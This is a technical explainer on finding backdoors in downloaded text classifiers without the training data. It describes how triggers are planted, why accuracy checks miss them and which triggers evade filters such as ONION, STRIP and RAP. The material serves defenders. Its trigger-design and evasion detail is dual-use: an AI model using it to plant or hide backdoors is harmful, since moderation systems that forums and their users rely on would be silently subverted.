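# Detecting backdoors in downloaded text classifiers without access to training data

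## What a deployer can and cannot check in a downloaded classifier

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam. Training a good one takes data and computing time, so many organizations download a checkpoint, a file of trained weights that someone else has published, and use it as it is or train it a little further on their own examples. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, or trojan, in such a model. A backdoored model works normally until the input has a trigger, which is a word, phrase, sentence structure or writing style that the attacker chose in advance. It then gives the label the attacker wants, called the target label.

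A forum might download a moderation classifier to label posts harmful or benign. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in it with "benign" as the target label, anyone who knows the trigger can post threats that the filter lets through. Researchers have built a very similar model, FriendliAI's *llama 3.2 1b instruct lora safety cls pls prefix pr010 nh500*. Its model card describes a small language model, fine-tuned to answer "safe" or "unsafe", that labels a harmful prompt safe when "pls" stands in front of it. Its makers released it so that others could test detection methods. The forum has to find out whether its download contains a similar backdoor. Malicious code hidden in model files is a different risk with its own scanners, and is not covered here.

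### From words to a label

Every text classifier first turns text into numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in most of the experiments below, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Each token has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix. This row is the token's embedding, and in the standard version of BERT it contains 768 numbers. Images need no such lookup because pixels are already numbers (*Attacks in NLP*, National Taiwan University lecture slides). This makes text triggers harder to search for, because a search procedure can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a word like "cf" with a different word.

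The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in BERT, which combine them so that each token's numbers depend on the tokens around it. A final layer converts the result into one score per label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If a post scores 2 for harmful and −1 for benign, the probability of harmful is e² / (e² + e⁻¹), or about 0.95.

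Training adjusts the weights in the embedding matrix and the layers in small steps to raise the probability of each training example's label. It cannot distinguish a good reason for a label from a bad one. If every training post that contains "cf" is labelled benign, weights that push such posts towards benign fit the data better, and training will tend to find them.

### Planting a backdoor

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, break the usual attack into three steps. The attacker picks a trigger, normally something rare, then inserts it into some of the training texts and changes their labels to the target label. Finally the attacker trains the model on the altered and unaltered texts together, which means looking for the weights θ that minimize

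Σ(clean texts) L(f(x; θ), y) + Σ(altered texts) L(f(x ⊕ τ; θ), y_target)

Here f is the classifier, x ⊕ τ is a text x with the trigger τ added, and L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the given label falls. Minimizing the first sum keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary text, and minimizing the second trains it to give the target label to text containing the trigger. Lowering one sum barely raises the other, since ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

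If the training set contains 5,000 harmful posts, the attacker of the moderation classifier might insert "cf" into 500 of them and relabel those 500 as benign. The test attacks in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) use the same proportion, altering 10% of the examples outside the target class. A single trigger word can reverse a classifier's prediction. Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, reproduces a scathing film review that a backdoored classifier rated negative with 91% confidence. After the word "screenplay" was inserted, the classifier rated the review positive with 95% confidence.

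An attacker can also add a backdoor while leaving most of the model unchanged. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes a method that changes only the embedding matrix row for a rare trigger word. In BERT that would be 768 numbers out of 110 million. The model doesn't use that row to process texts without the word, so its results on those texts don't change.

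Fine-tuning a downloaded classifier on clean examples does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) designed an attack to survive fine-tuning. They first replaced the trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words already associated with the target label. They then trained the backdoor, penalizing weight changes that conflicted with those expected from the victim's fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a clean offensive-language dataset, the triggers still flipped 96.7–100% of toxic texts to non-toxic, even when the attacker had seen only a similar dataset. More aggressive fine-tuning lowered the flip rate to 82–100% on toxicity and 50–63% on film-review sentiment.

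### Why test accuracy looks normal

The obvious check is to run the model on labelled texts and count the errors. The trouble is that the test texts do not contain the trigger. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, planted several backdoors in BERT classifiers for offensive language, with "Not Offensive" as the target label, and got these results on a test set of 859 texts:

| BERT classifier | Accuracy on clean texts | Triggered offensive texts that got the target label |
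|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 82.88% | – |
| Rare-word trigger | 81.96% | 100% |
| Fixed-sentence trigger | 82.90% | 100% |
| Sentence-structure trigger | 82.54% | 99.19% |

The largest loss of accuracy is 0.92 percentage points, or about eight texts. For an accuracy of 83% on 859 texts, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.3 points, and it rises to 2.7 points for a deployer with only 200 clean texts. The deployer also has no untampered version of the classifier to compare with. An attacker therefore doesn't need to falsify the accuracy figure on the download page, because the true figure is no evidence of whether the classifier has a backdoor.

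Accuracy tests can catch crude backdoors, so a bad score is a reason to reject a checkpoint. When Kurita and colleagues poisoned a spam filter with the crudest method, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) fell from 99 to 41. Their more careful method kept the score at 98.8, though its triggers then worked on fewer than 60% of spam emails. A good score is therefore little reason to trust a checkpoint.

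### The deployer's position

The deployer has the model's weights, and so can run it on any text as often as they like, read the numbers inside each layer, and compute gradients, which show how the output would shift if an embedding changed slightly. The deployer also has some computing time and some clean texts, perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred, that are correctly labelled and free of triggers. Sometimes the deployer also has reference models, which are similar models known to be clean or backdoored, and can use them to calibrate a detector.

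The deployer lacks the training data and does not know whether the classifier has any backdoors, how many it has, or what their triggers and target labels are.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced its *TrojAI* programme in 2019 and asked teams to detect backdoors in finished models before deployment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the teams' detectors on clean and backdoored models it had withheld from them, in rounds that covered text, images and other kinds of input. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how a backdoored model might reach a deployer. Someone takes a popular model from a public platform such as Hugging Face, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name. Comparing the file's cryptographic hash with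 the original publisher's would expose this swap. But as Kurita and colleagues note, this check relies on trusting the publisher, who may be the attacker.

Many defences search the training set for poisoned examples, for instance by looking for an odd word that keeps appearing with one label. These defences suit someone who trains a model on a dataset from elsewhere. Qi and colleagues note in *Hidden Killer* that this person can inspect every example and discard the suspicious ones, while the user of a third-party model cannot, because the attacker controlled both the data and the training. The downloaded checkpoint does not include the training examples. Asking the publisher for them would not solve the problem, because a dishonest publisher can supply a clean dataset after training on a different one, or after editing the embedding of one rare word by hand. A deployer who did have a complete,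 trustworthy dataset could train a classifier on it instead of downloading one. For the same reason, TrojAI left the search for poisoned data largely out of scope and concentrated on the finished model.

### Checking the model and checking its inputs

The deployer can still check the model and its inputs. Model-level detection looks for a backdoor in the model before deployment. Input-level detection looks for a trigger in each incoming text while the model is in use. Cheng and colleagues call these model inspection and sample inspection.

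A simple model-level check, which Kurita and colleagues tried, is to insert each vocabulary word separately into a sample of texts and count how often it flips the label. Rare words that flip nearly every label are suspected triggers. The planted words stood out clearly from other words of similar rarity in their backdoored sentiment and toxicity classifiers, but less so in the spam filter. With 30,000 words and 100 harmful posts, the check takes three million classifications, which is feasible. For three-word phrases, there are 27 trillion candidates to try on each post, which is too many to test.

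A model-level check can justify rejecting a checkpoint, and some checks also produce a candidate trigger that a person can examine. An alarm does not prove an attack, however. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a model that keeps misclassifying one category may be backdoored or may just be badly trained. Models that nobody has tampered with can also have natural triggers, which are words or phrases that happen to flip their predictions. If the check finds nothing, the deployer knows only that this detector did not find a trigger of the kinds it can look for.

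Input-level detection looks for triggers in individual inputs, without determining whether the model has a backdoor. The forum can put a filter in front of its classifier and hold back any post that appears to contain a trigger, or delete the suspicious words and classify what remains. Each result applies to only one post, so a month without alarms does not show that the model is clean. The backdoor may not have been used yet, or the filter may be unable to detect its triggers. The filter also adds computation to every post. It can act only once an attacker has begun to use the backdoor, and any triggered post it misses reaches the classifier.

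### What a trigger can look like

The effectiveness of either kind of check depends heavily on the trigger. The simplest trigger is a rare word. Kurita and colleagues used "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", meaningless strings that seldom occur in books. The string's position in the text made practically no difference.

A trigger can also be a common phrase. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) gives the example of "Apple iPhone", which makes a sentiment classifier predict "positive". Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers and made a classifier label every negative review positive. Such triggers look innocent in a text, but IARPA points out that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it will go off by accident and make people suspicious.

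A third kind of trigger is a whole sentence. An early attack on film-review classifiers inserted "I watched this 3D movie", and *Hidden Killer* tested "no cross, no crown" on offensive-language data. A fixed sentence is reliable and easy to insert, but it tends to read awkwardly in the surrounding text.

With a syntactic trigger, the attacker rewrites the text into an unusual sentence structure and adds no particular words. In *Hidden Killer*, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", where the opening subordinate clause is the trigger. Human readers are poor at spotting syntactic triggers. Annotators tried to pick out the machine-altered reviews from a mix of 40 triggered and 160 normal ones. Their F1 score on the triggered reviews was 87 for inserted sentences, 73 for inserted words and 10 for the syntactic trigger.

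Writing style can also serve as a trigger. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used a language model to rewrite texts in the style of the Bible, so that "a stunning lyrical work" became "a mighty work of the lord". The style trigger made a BERT-based hate-speech classifier label 90.7% of hateful texts "Clean". It lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by about 2.5 points, more than the word and sentence triggers did, presumably because style is a vaguer feature for a model to learn. Syntax and style triggers are both dynamic, meaning that what the attacker adds varies from input to input. TrojAI's text rounds used words and short phrases as triggers, but not style.

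Any of these can also be made to work only under a certain condition. Reese and colleagues describe image examples in which a coloured patch works only at the bottom left of a traffic sign, or only on one type of sign. To teach the model the second condition, they also put the patch on other signs during training and left those labels correct. In the moderation classifier, a phrase might similarly work only at the start of a post, and a check that appends candidate phrases to the end would miss it. The condition can also be the source class, which is the correct label of the texts the attacker wants to change. This matters when there are more than two labels. If the forum's classifier distinguishes threats, spam and benign posts, a trigger might let threats through but not spam, and a deployer who tried it only on spam would see nothing wrong.

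### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered texts that the classifier gives the target label, counting only texts whose correct label is different. If an attacker adds the trigger to 200 harmful posts and the classifier labels 190 of them benign, the ASR is 95%. Kurita and colleagues call this the label flip rate. It should be compared with a baseline, because every classifier makes some mistakes. In their toxicity experiments, an untampered model labelled 7.3% of the triggered toxic texts non-toxic.

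Detectors need their own measures. The false negative rate is the share of backdoored models that a detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Suppose a detector gives four backdoored models probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of being backdoored, and gives four clean models 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the deployer rejects anything above 0.5, both rates are one in four. For input filters, the same two rates apply to texts instead of models, and Cheng and colleagues call them the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, a filter on a forum with 100,000 untriggered posts a day would stop 1,000 of them.

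Both rates depend on where the deployer sets the threshold, but ROC-AUC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In the example, the backdoored model scores higher in 13 of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

Cross-entropy measures how good the detector's probabilities are. It is the average, over all the models, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct label, so lower is better. The backdoored model with a score of 0.9 contributes −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and the clean one with a score of 0.7 contributes −ln(1 − 0.7) = 1.20. The average over all eight models is 0.51. A detector that gave every model a score of 0.5 would get 0.69.

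Now halve every score and keep the threshold at 0.5:

| | False negative rate | False positive rate | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 25% | 25% | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Halved scores | 100% | 0% | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The models' ranking is unchanged, so ROC-AUC stays the same, but the detector now misses every backdoor and its cross-entropy is slightly worse than that of a detector that always outputs 0.5. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit for confident errors, so assigning a backdoor probability of 1.0 to a single clean model makes the average infinite. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI used cross-entropy as its main measure at first, and the teams spent considerable effort adjusting their probabilities and clipping them away from 0 and 1. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC to focus on whether detectors could distinguish backdoored models from clean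 ones. A deployer with one checkpoint to judge still has to choose a threshold, which a high ROC-AUC does not provide.

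## Removing improbable words from inputs: ONION and perplexity filtering

An attacker who inserts the trigger "cf" into a threatening message adds a string that hardly any writer would put there. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore filters inputs by deleting the words that fit their surroundings worst, then passes the rest of the text to the classifier. A separate language model scores how well each word fits, so the filter works the same way with any classifier and needs neither the training data nor a guess at the trigger.

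### Scoring each word

A language model estimates how likely each word is, given the words before it. Perplexity condenses these estimates into one number for a text of n words:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. A very improbable word raises the average negative log-probability, and therefore the perplexity.

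ONION uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and takes four steps:

1. Compute the perplexity p₀ of the whole text.
2. Delete word i, leave the others in place, and compute the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. Do this for each word in turn.
3. Give each word the score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, which is how far the perplexity falls when that word goes.
4. Delete every word whose score is above a threshold, and classify what remains.

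Suppose someone posts "I know where you cf live and I am coming" on the forum. With invented numbers, the whole post has a perplexity of 420, and three of its words score as follows:

| Word deleted | Perplexity of the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cf | 60 | 360 |
| coming | 405 | 15 |
| know | 455 | −35 |

Deleting "cf" makes the sentence much easier to predict. Deleting "coming" has little effect, and deleting "know" makes the sentence harder to predict, so "know" has a negative score. With a threshold of 50, ONION removes only "cf", and the moderation classifier receives the threat without the trigger.

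On real inputs, the filter can also delete harmless words. In one film review that Qi and colleagues reproduce, it deleted "screen" along with the trigger "mn". The backdoor stayed inactive, and losing "screen" made practically no difference to the prediction.

### The threshold and the cost

The deployer uses clean texts to set the threshold. A lower threshold catches more triggers but also deletes more ordinary words, so the deployer lowers it step by step, runs the filtered texts through the classifier, and stops before accuracy falls too far. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, reran ONION and allowed an accuracy loss of at most 2%. With 200 clean texts, a 2% loss is about four texts, so a few unusual examples can change the threshold.

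A text of n words needs n + 1 perplexity calculations, so a 25-word post takes 26 runs of a language model. Even the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, is slightly larger than BERT. Li and colleagues measured an average of 1.26 seconds per tweet. At that speed, 100,000 forum posts, one day's worth on a busy forum, would take 35 hours of computing. The calculations can run in parallel on more hardware, but the filter may well need more computing than the classifier it protects.

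### The original experiments

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film-review sentiment, offensive tweets and news topics. Their classifiers were BERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They also tested BERT after further fine-tuning on clean data.

Three of the five attacks inserted rare, medium-frequency and common words, respectively. The fourth also inserted rare words, but used Kurita and colleagues' method to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning. The fifth inserted a fixed sentence. The four word-based attacks put one trigger word in each review, three in each tweet and five in each news text. The table gives the ASR for BERT before and after filtering. The row for Kurita and colleagues' method gives results for BERT after clean fine-tuning, the only setting that attack was designed for.

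| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 38% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 52% |
| Medium-frequency words | 100% → 33% | 100% → 23% | 100% → 13% |
| Common words | 93% → 39% | 99% → 23% | 100% → 13% |
| Rare words, Kurita and colleagues' method | 100% → 62% | 100% → 50% | 99% → 64% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% → 76% | 100% → 59% | 100% → 37% |

Across all the classifiers, ASR fell by an average of 56 percentage points, while accuracy on clean texts fell by only 0.99 points. However, a trigger that still works half the time gives an attacker a usable backdoor.

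In the rare-word attack on film reviews, ONION missed the trigger in 222 of 912 reviews, and all 222 got the target label. It removed the trigger from the other 690, and 18% of those still got the target label. Most of that 18% is probably ordinary error, since *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) found that even untampered classifiers gave the target label to around 20% of triggered texts. Deleting the trigger therefore disables the backdoor, and ONION's weakness is the quarter of triggers it misses. If an attacker can reword a post and try again, and each attempt has an independent 24% chance of keeping its trigger, five attempts give a 75% chance that at least one gets through.

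### Triggers that fit the text

ONION tests words one at a time, so it works badly when the trigger is a fixed sentence. Deleting "watched" from "I watched this 3D movie" leaves "I this 3D movie", which is less probable, so ONION gives "watched" a low or negative score and keeps it. Deleting the whole sentence might lower the perplexity, but ONION does not test this.

Published results for this trigger vary widely. For BERT classifying film reviews, with some version of the "I watched this movie" sentence as the trigger, the ASR after filtering was 31% in *Mind the Style of Text!*, 76% in the original experiments, 81% in *Hidden Killer*, and about 96% in the tests by Cui and colleagues and in those by Li and colleagues. The papers used different wordings of the sentence and different training settings, and none of them isolates the cause of the variation, so a deployer should not rely on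 the lower figures.

Even a trigger phrase that isn't fluent can be hard for ONION to remove. One backdoored model from TrojAI had the trigger "mostly fixer embodiment conscience". Deleting any one of these words leaves three others that fit no better, so a single word's score can be much smaller than the drop in perplexity from deleting the whole phrase.

Qi and colleagues also tried deleting combinations of words, using a genetic algorithm that keeps and recombines the shortened texts with the lowest perplexity. On offensive tweets, this cut the fixed sentence's ASR to 16%, compared with 59% for ordinary ONION. However, accuracy fell by 3.3 points instead of 1.3, and the search could run for 20 rounds with 60 versions of each text. They judged the method no better than ordinary ONION overall and too slow to be practical.

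Syntactic triggers add no stray word for ONION to delete. In *Hidden Killer*, film reviews with the syntactic trigger were more predictable than normal reviews, with an average perplexity of 187 compared with 224. Style triggers can make a text less predictable, and Cui and colleagues measured an average perplexity increase of 228 on film reviews, but the unusual wording is spread across the text, so deleting a single word does not remove it.

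The ASR for BERT barely moved in either case:

| Trigger and task | ASR before ONION | ASR after ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic, film reviews | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Syntactic, offensive tweets | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Style, film reviews | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| Style, hate speech | 90.7% | 89.2% |

The first two rows come from *Hidden Killer* and the last two from *Mind the Style of Text!*, both by Qi and colleagues. On hate speech, the filter gave almost no protection against the style backdoor and lowered the backdoored classifier's accuracy on clean texts from 89.9% to 85.1%.

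Cui and colleagues ran ONION independently on film reviews and got a worse result. The filter cut the rare-word ASR from 100% to 20.5%, but the ASR of the syntactic trigger rose from 86% to 93% and that of the style trigger from 77% to 83%. Accuracy on clean texts fell by about 4 to 7 points. ASR probably rose for these two triggers because deleting ordinary words damages the text and causes extra mistakes, some of which favour the attacker. These weaknesses remain unsolved. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes style triggers as strongly resistant to ONION, and *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) calls perplexity defences insufficient against sentence and syntactic triggers.

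In the original experiments, ONION stopped common trigger words at least as well as rare ones on tweets and news, presumably because a common word in the wrong place is still improbable. Li and colleagues found the same on those two tasks, though on film reviews ONION cut the ASR by only 39 points for common words, compared with 71 for rare ones.

A common word is much harder to catch when it also suits the sentence, as "Apple iPhone" does in a post about phones. The attack in *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021) replaces words already in the text, using a particular combination of substitutions as the trigger. Its ASR was nearly 100%, and existing defences had great difficulty detecting it.

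Long texts hide even crude triggers, because perplexity is based on an average over the whole text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a normal text has a perplexity of 90 and that an inserted word has a probability of about 1 in 160,000. Deleting that word lowers the perplexity by about 41 in a 20-word text but by only 3 in a 230-word text, which is no more than deleting many ordinary words would. When Li and colleagues ran ONION on full-length film reviews averaging 228 words, it reduced ASR by only 0.14 points on average, even though each review in the word attacks contained five trigger words. Splitting long posts into sentences and filtering each one separately should restore much of the signal for inserted words.

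### Slang, misspelling and code

Forum posts contain more usernames, typing errors, new slang and code than film reviews and news do, and GPT-2 can assign these a very low probability even when no attacker is involved. Even in film reviews, ONION deleted an average of 0.63 words from each normal text, most of them rare words. About 29% of normal reviews lost at least one word, and at that rate the forum could not treat every deletion as a sign of an attack.

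Li and colleagues provide some evidence on noisier text, though for a different detector. They used ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognize replaced words, and flagged a text as suspicious if the model judged even one word to be a replacement. This flagged 24% of clean film-review sentences and 74% of clean tweets, a difference they attribute to how noisy tweets are.

ONION lowered an untampered BERT classifier's accuracy on offensive tweets by only 0.7 points, partly because tuning keeps the threshold high enough to protect accuracy. If innocent posts contain many improbable words, the deployer has to raise the threshold, and more triggers will remain in the text.

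A small average loss can also hide a serious problem for moderation, because the improbable word may be the harmful one. If ONION deletes "st4b" from "I will st4b you tonight", the classifier receives "I will you tonight" and may well label it benign. Someone who knows nothing about the backdoor could then get threats past the filter just by misspelling them. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a related problem with a defence for language models that involves deleting words and testing whether the response changes. Deleting a sensitive word from a harmful prompt can change the response a lot even when the prompt has no trigger.

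The forum can avoid this failure by classifying each post twice, before and after filtering, and blocking it if either result is "harmful". This works because the forum knows which wrong label would hurt it most. However, a false alarm from either pass now blocks a post.

The language model should also match the kind of text the classifier receives. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applied ONION to source code and replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same architecture but was trained on code. A forum's operators could similarly fine-tune a language model on old posts, which don't need labels. That should make familiar slang less suspicious, though it wouldn't help detect a fluent trigger.

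### Newer filters and paraphrasing

A stronger language model should predict slang and names better than GPT-2 and so delete fewer innocent words, but it has the same limitation, because it is also unlikely to give a natural sentence a low probability. *MemPoison* (2026) still used GPT-2 to filter texts before an AI agent stored them in its long-term memory, rejecting any text whose total perplexity was too high. An older attack succeeded 4% of the time with a limit of 75 and 36% of the time with a limit of 200. The paper's own attack wrote more natural texts, and the filter could not suppress it as effectively without making the agent noticeably less useful. These tests concerned agents rather than classifiers, but a forum faces the same trade-off.

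Paraphrasing is a more promising repair, since it changes the whole text and doesn't have to locate the trigger first. Qi and colleagues tried two versions in *Hidden Killer*. The first translated each review into Chinese and back with Google Translate. The second rewrote it into a very common sentence structure. For BERT on film reviews, they obtained these results:

| | No defence | Translated and back | Common structure |
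|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, rare word | 100% | 50% | 58% |
| ASR, fixed sentence | 100% | 54% | 66% |
| ASR, syntactic trigger | 98% | 92% | 62% |
| Accuracy of an untampered classifier | 92% | 85% | 82% |

Translation left most of the syntactic triggers working. The structural rewrite did better because its designers knew what they were trying to remove, which a deployer wouldn't know. Both reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs so much that Qi and colleagues considered them impractical.

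Paraphrasing inputs with a large language model offers a much better trade-off between stopping attacks and preserving accuracy than translating them does. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) planted backdoors in language models that users build by merging several existing models, then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase every input. On three classification tasks, the ASR fell from 100% to between 38% and 45%, while the backdoored models' accuracy fell by less than two points.

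Whether paraphrasing removes a trigger depends heavily on the instruction given to the paraphraser. *ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5, when simply asked to paraphrase, tended to swap a few words for synonyms. In the paper's examples, this left a syntactic trigger, a Bible-style trigger and the trigger word "likelihood" in place. ParaFuzz therefore searches for a better instruction. It first uses trigger inversion, a search for inputs that force a chosen label, to make artificial triggered texts from the deployer's clean ones. It then repeatedly alters the instruction and keeps versions that separate the two sets. One successful instruction asked for sentences "gossiping like a school girl", which turned a Bible-style review into casual speech and restored its correct label.

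ParaFuzz flags a text if its label changes after paraphrasing. Its average F1 score over the tested attacks was 90.1, compared with 80.3 for ONION. The paraphrases came from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so a current model would probably follow the instructions better. But some of the errors come from the task itself, because a model that tries to preserve a text's meaning can mistake the trigger for part of that meaning. Given a review containing the trigger "mostly fixer embodiment conscience", GPT-3.5 wrote about a book "for fixing your conscience".

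Paraphrasing is also harder to use in content moderation, because the paraphraser may soften a threat or refuse to rewrite it. If it turns a threat containing the trigger into a polite complaint, the classifier will label both versions benign and the filter will detect no change in the label. But a faithful paraphrase should keep the names of people, products and companies, so it will usually keep a trigger such as "Apple iPhone".

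## Perturbing an input and watching the prediction: STRIP and RAP

ONION examines only the text, but the classifier's response to the text can reveal a trigger even when the text reads naturally. The label of a post without a trigger depends on many of its words, so changing most of them should lower the classifier's confidence. When a trigger produces the label, the other words hardly matter, so confidence should stay high as long as the trigger remains.

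*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to filter images. It laid other pictures over each input and measured how much the predicted labels varied. On two standard image datasets, the filter flagged every input with a trigger and no clean ones.

The premise also holds for simple text triggers. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained backdoored BERT classifiers on Amazon reviews, with "cf" as the trigger and "positive" as the target label. They then inserted "cf" into 20,000 strings of random words, and the classifiers labelled more than 99.5% of them positive.

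### How STRIP works on text

Two pictures can be blended, but two texts cannot, so Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, swapped words instead. Their version, STRIP-ViTA (for vision, text and audio), takes five steps for each incoming text:

1. Make N copies of the text. The main experiments used 100.
2. For each copy, draw a random clean text and pick out its most distinctive words, meaning those that are frequent in that text but rare in others.
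3. Put these words in place of randomly chosen words in the copy, so that 70% of its words change.
4. Classify every copy, compute the entropy of each prediction, and take the average.
5. Flag the original text if the average is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For a classifier that gives its M labels the probabilities p₁ to p_M, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A prediction of (0.99, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits. A prediction of (0.6, 0.4) has an entropy of 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.97 bits, close to the two-label maximum of 1 bit.

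Suppose someone sends the forum a threat containing a trigger. If the trigger survives in every copy and the classifier scores each one 0.99 for benign, the average entropy is 0.08. The copies of an innocent post mix its words with other people's, so many of their predictions should be closer to (0.6, 0.4), and the average entropy should be much higher.

The deployer sets the threshold by choosing a false rejection rate, the share of clean texts that the filter may wrongly flag. At a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 20th-lowest entropy among 2,000 clean texts, but only the second-lowest among 200. Each classifier needs its own threshold. At a rate of 3%, the threshold was 0.29 bits for a film-review classifier with two labels and 0.59 bits for a consumer-complaint classifier with ten. STRIP needs no reference models and uses only the output probabilities, so it would also work on a classifier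 behind a web service.

Gao and colleagues tested three backdoored text classifiers, all older and smaller than BERT. The table gives the share of triggered texts that the filter missed at each false rejection rate.

| Classifier | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BiLSTM | 19.9% | 7.1% | 2.05% | 0.65% |
| Complaints, BiLSTM | 36.9% | 19.6% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 13.1% | 6.1% | 0.15% | 0.05% |

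The paper's abstract gives the average as 1.1% for a false rejection rate of 3%, but the three figures in that column average 1.9%. At a 3% false rejection rate, the filter would also hold back 3,000 of the forum's 100,000 innocent posts a day. Reducing that to 500 a day would let through 13% to 37% of the triggered texts.

For classifiers with two labels, the replacement words come only from clean texts with the label the classifier did not predict. The film-review results depend on this refinement, without which the filter missed 10.3% of triggered reviews at the 3% setting instead of 2.05%. The forum would test a post labelled "benign" by replacing some of its words with words from harmful posts, which should change the prediction for an innocent post much more than random words would.

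### How RAP works

Yang and colleagues replaced the many random changes with one carefully chosen change. In their example, adding the sentence "It was terrible!" to a favourable review sharply lowers the probability of "positive", but barely changes it for an unfavourable review that a trigger has made the model classify as positive. RAP (robustness-aware perturbations) does the same with a single word whose effect the deployer can adjust.

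The deployer first decides which label to protect, meaning the one an attacker would most likely want. For the forum this is "benign". The deployer then picks a rare word and tunes only its row in the embedding matrix, which leaves predictions on other texts unchanged. For a clean text x, let δ(x) be the fall in the protected label's probability when the word is added at the start. With the default weighting, tuning minimizes the average, over clean texts with the protected label, of

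max(0, c_low − δ(x)) + max(0, δ(x) − c_up)

The first term penalizes falls smaller than c_low, which might be 0.1. The second penalizes falls larger than c_up, because a word strong enough to overturn any prediction could also overturn those caused by the trigger.

The threshold again comes from clean texts. For a false rejection rate of 1%, the defender sets it so that adding the tuned word lowers the probability by less than the threshold in only 1% of those texts. When the classifier labels a new post benign, the filter adds the word, classifies the post again, and flags it if the probability drops by less than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.08. An innocent post might drop from 0.97 to 0.80, a difference of 0.17, and pass. A threat containing "cf" might drop only 0.01, from 0.99 to 0.98, and be flagged.

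Yang and colleagues explain this resistance by comparing backdoor training with adversarial training, in which a model learns to keep its answer when its input is perturbed. During backdoor training the trigger appears in many different texts, always with the same label, so the model learns to ignore everything around it. They also prove that a suitable perturbation exists if a sufficiently small change can lower the probability for every clean text by the required amount, though only experiments can show whether a real classifier meets that condition. They report that it is very hard, and sometimes impossible, to find an existing word with a controlled effect on all clean texts, so RAP tunes one.

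RAP requires more of the deployer than STRIP does. The deployer needs access to the weights, a set of clean texts with the protected label, and a correct guess about which label the attacker is targeting. An attacker who wants to silence a rival might plant a backdoor that makes the classifier label innocent posts as harmful, and a filter that protects the "benign" label would never examine those posts. Yang and colleagues suggest protecting each label in turn, which requires a tuned word and clean texts for every label.

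In their experiments on BERT, each triggered text contained only one trigger word or sentence. They set all three filters to a false rejection rate of 1% on the clean texts used for calibration, and on new toxicity data the actual rates were between 0.7% and 1.6%. The target label was "inoffensive". These are the shares of triggered texts that each filter missed:

| Data and trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
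|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, fixed sentence | 29.9% | 93.6% | 0.03% |
| Twitter, rare word | 10.8% | 52.2% | 0.00% |
| Twitter, rare word, only its embedding changed | 87.9% | 55.9% | 0.18% |
| Jigsaw comments, fixed sentence | 82.8% | 98.7% | 0.08% |
| Jigsaw comments, rare word | 72.8% | 27.7% | 0.00% |
| Jigsaw comments, rare word, only its embedding changed | 68.8% | 27.2% | 9.67% |

On three sets of product, film and business reviews, RAP missed at most 1.4%, while STRIP missed between 1% and 48%. ONION missed 3% to 8% of the rare words in those reviews, far fewer than in the toxicity data. Yang and colleagues attribute this to ONION also deleting rare offensive words, which RAP leaves in place.

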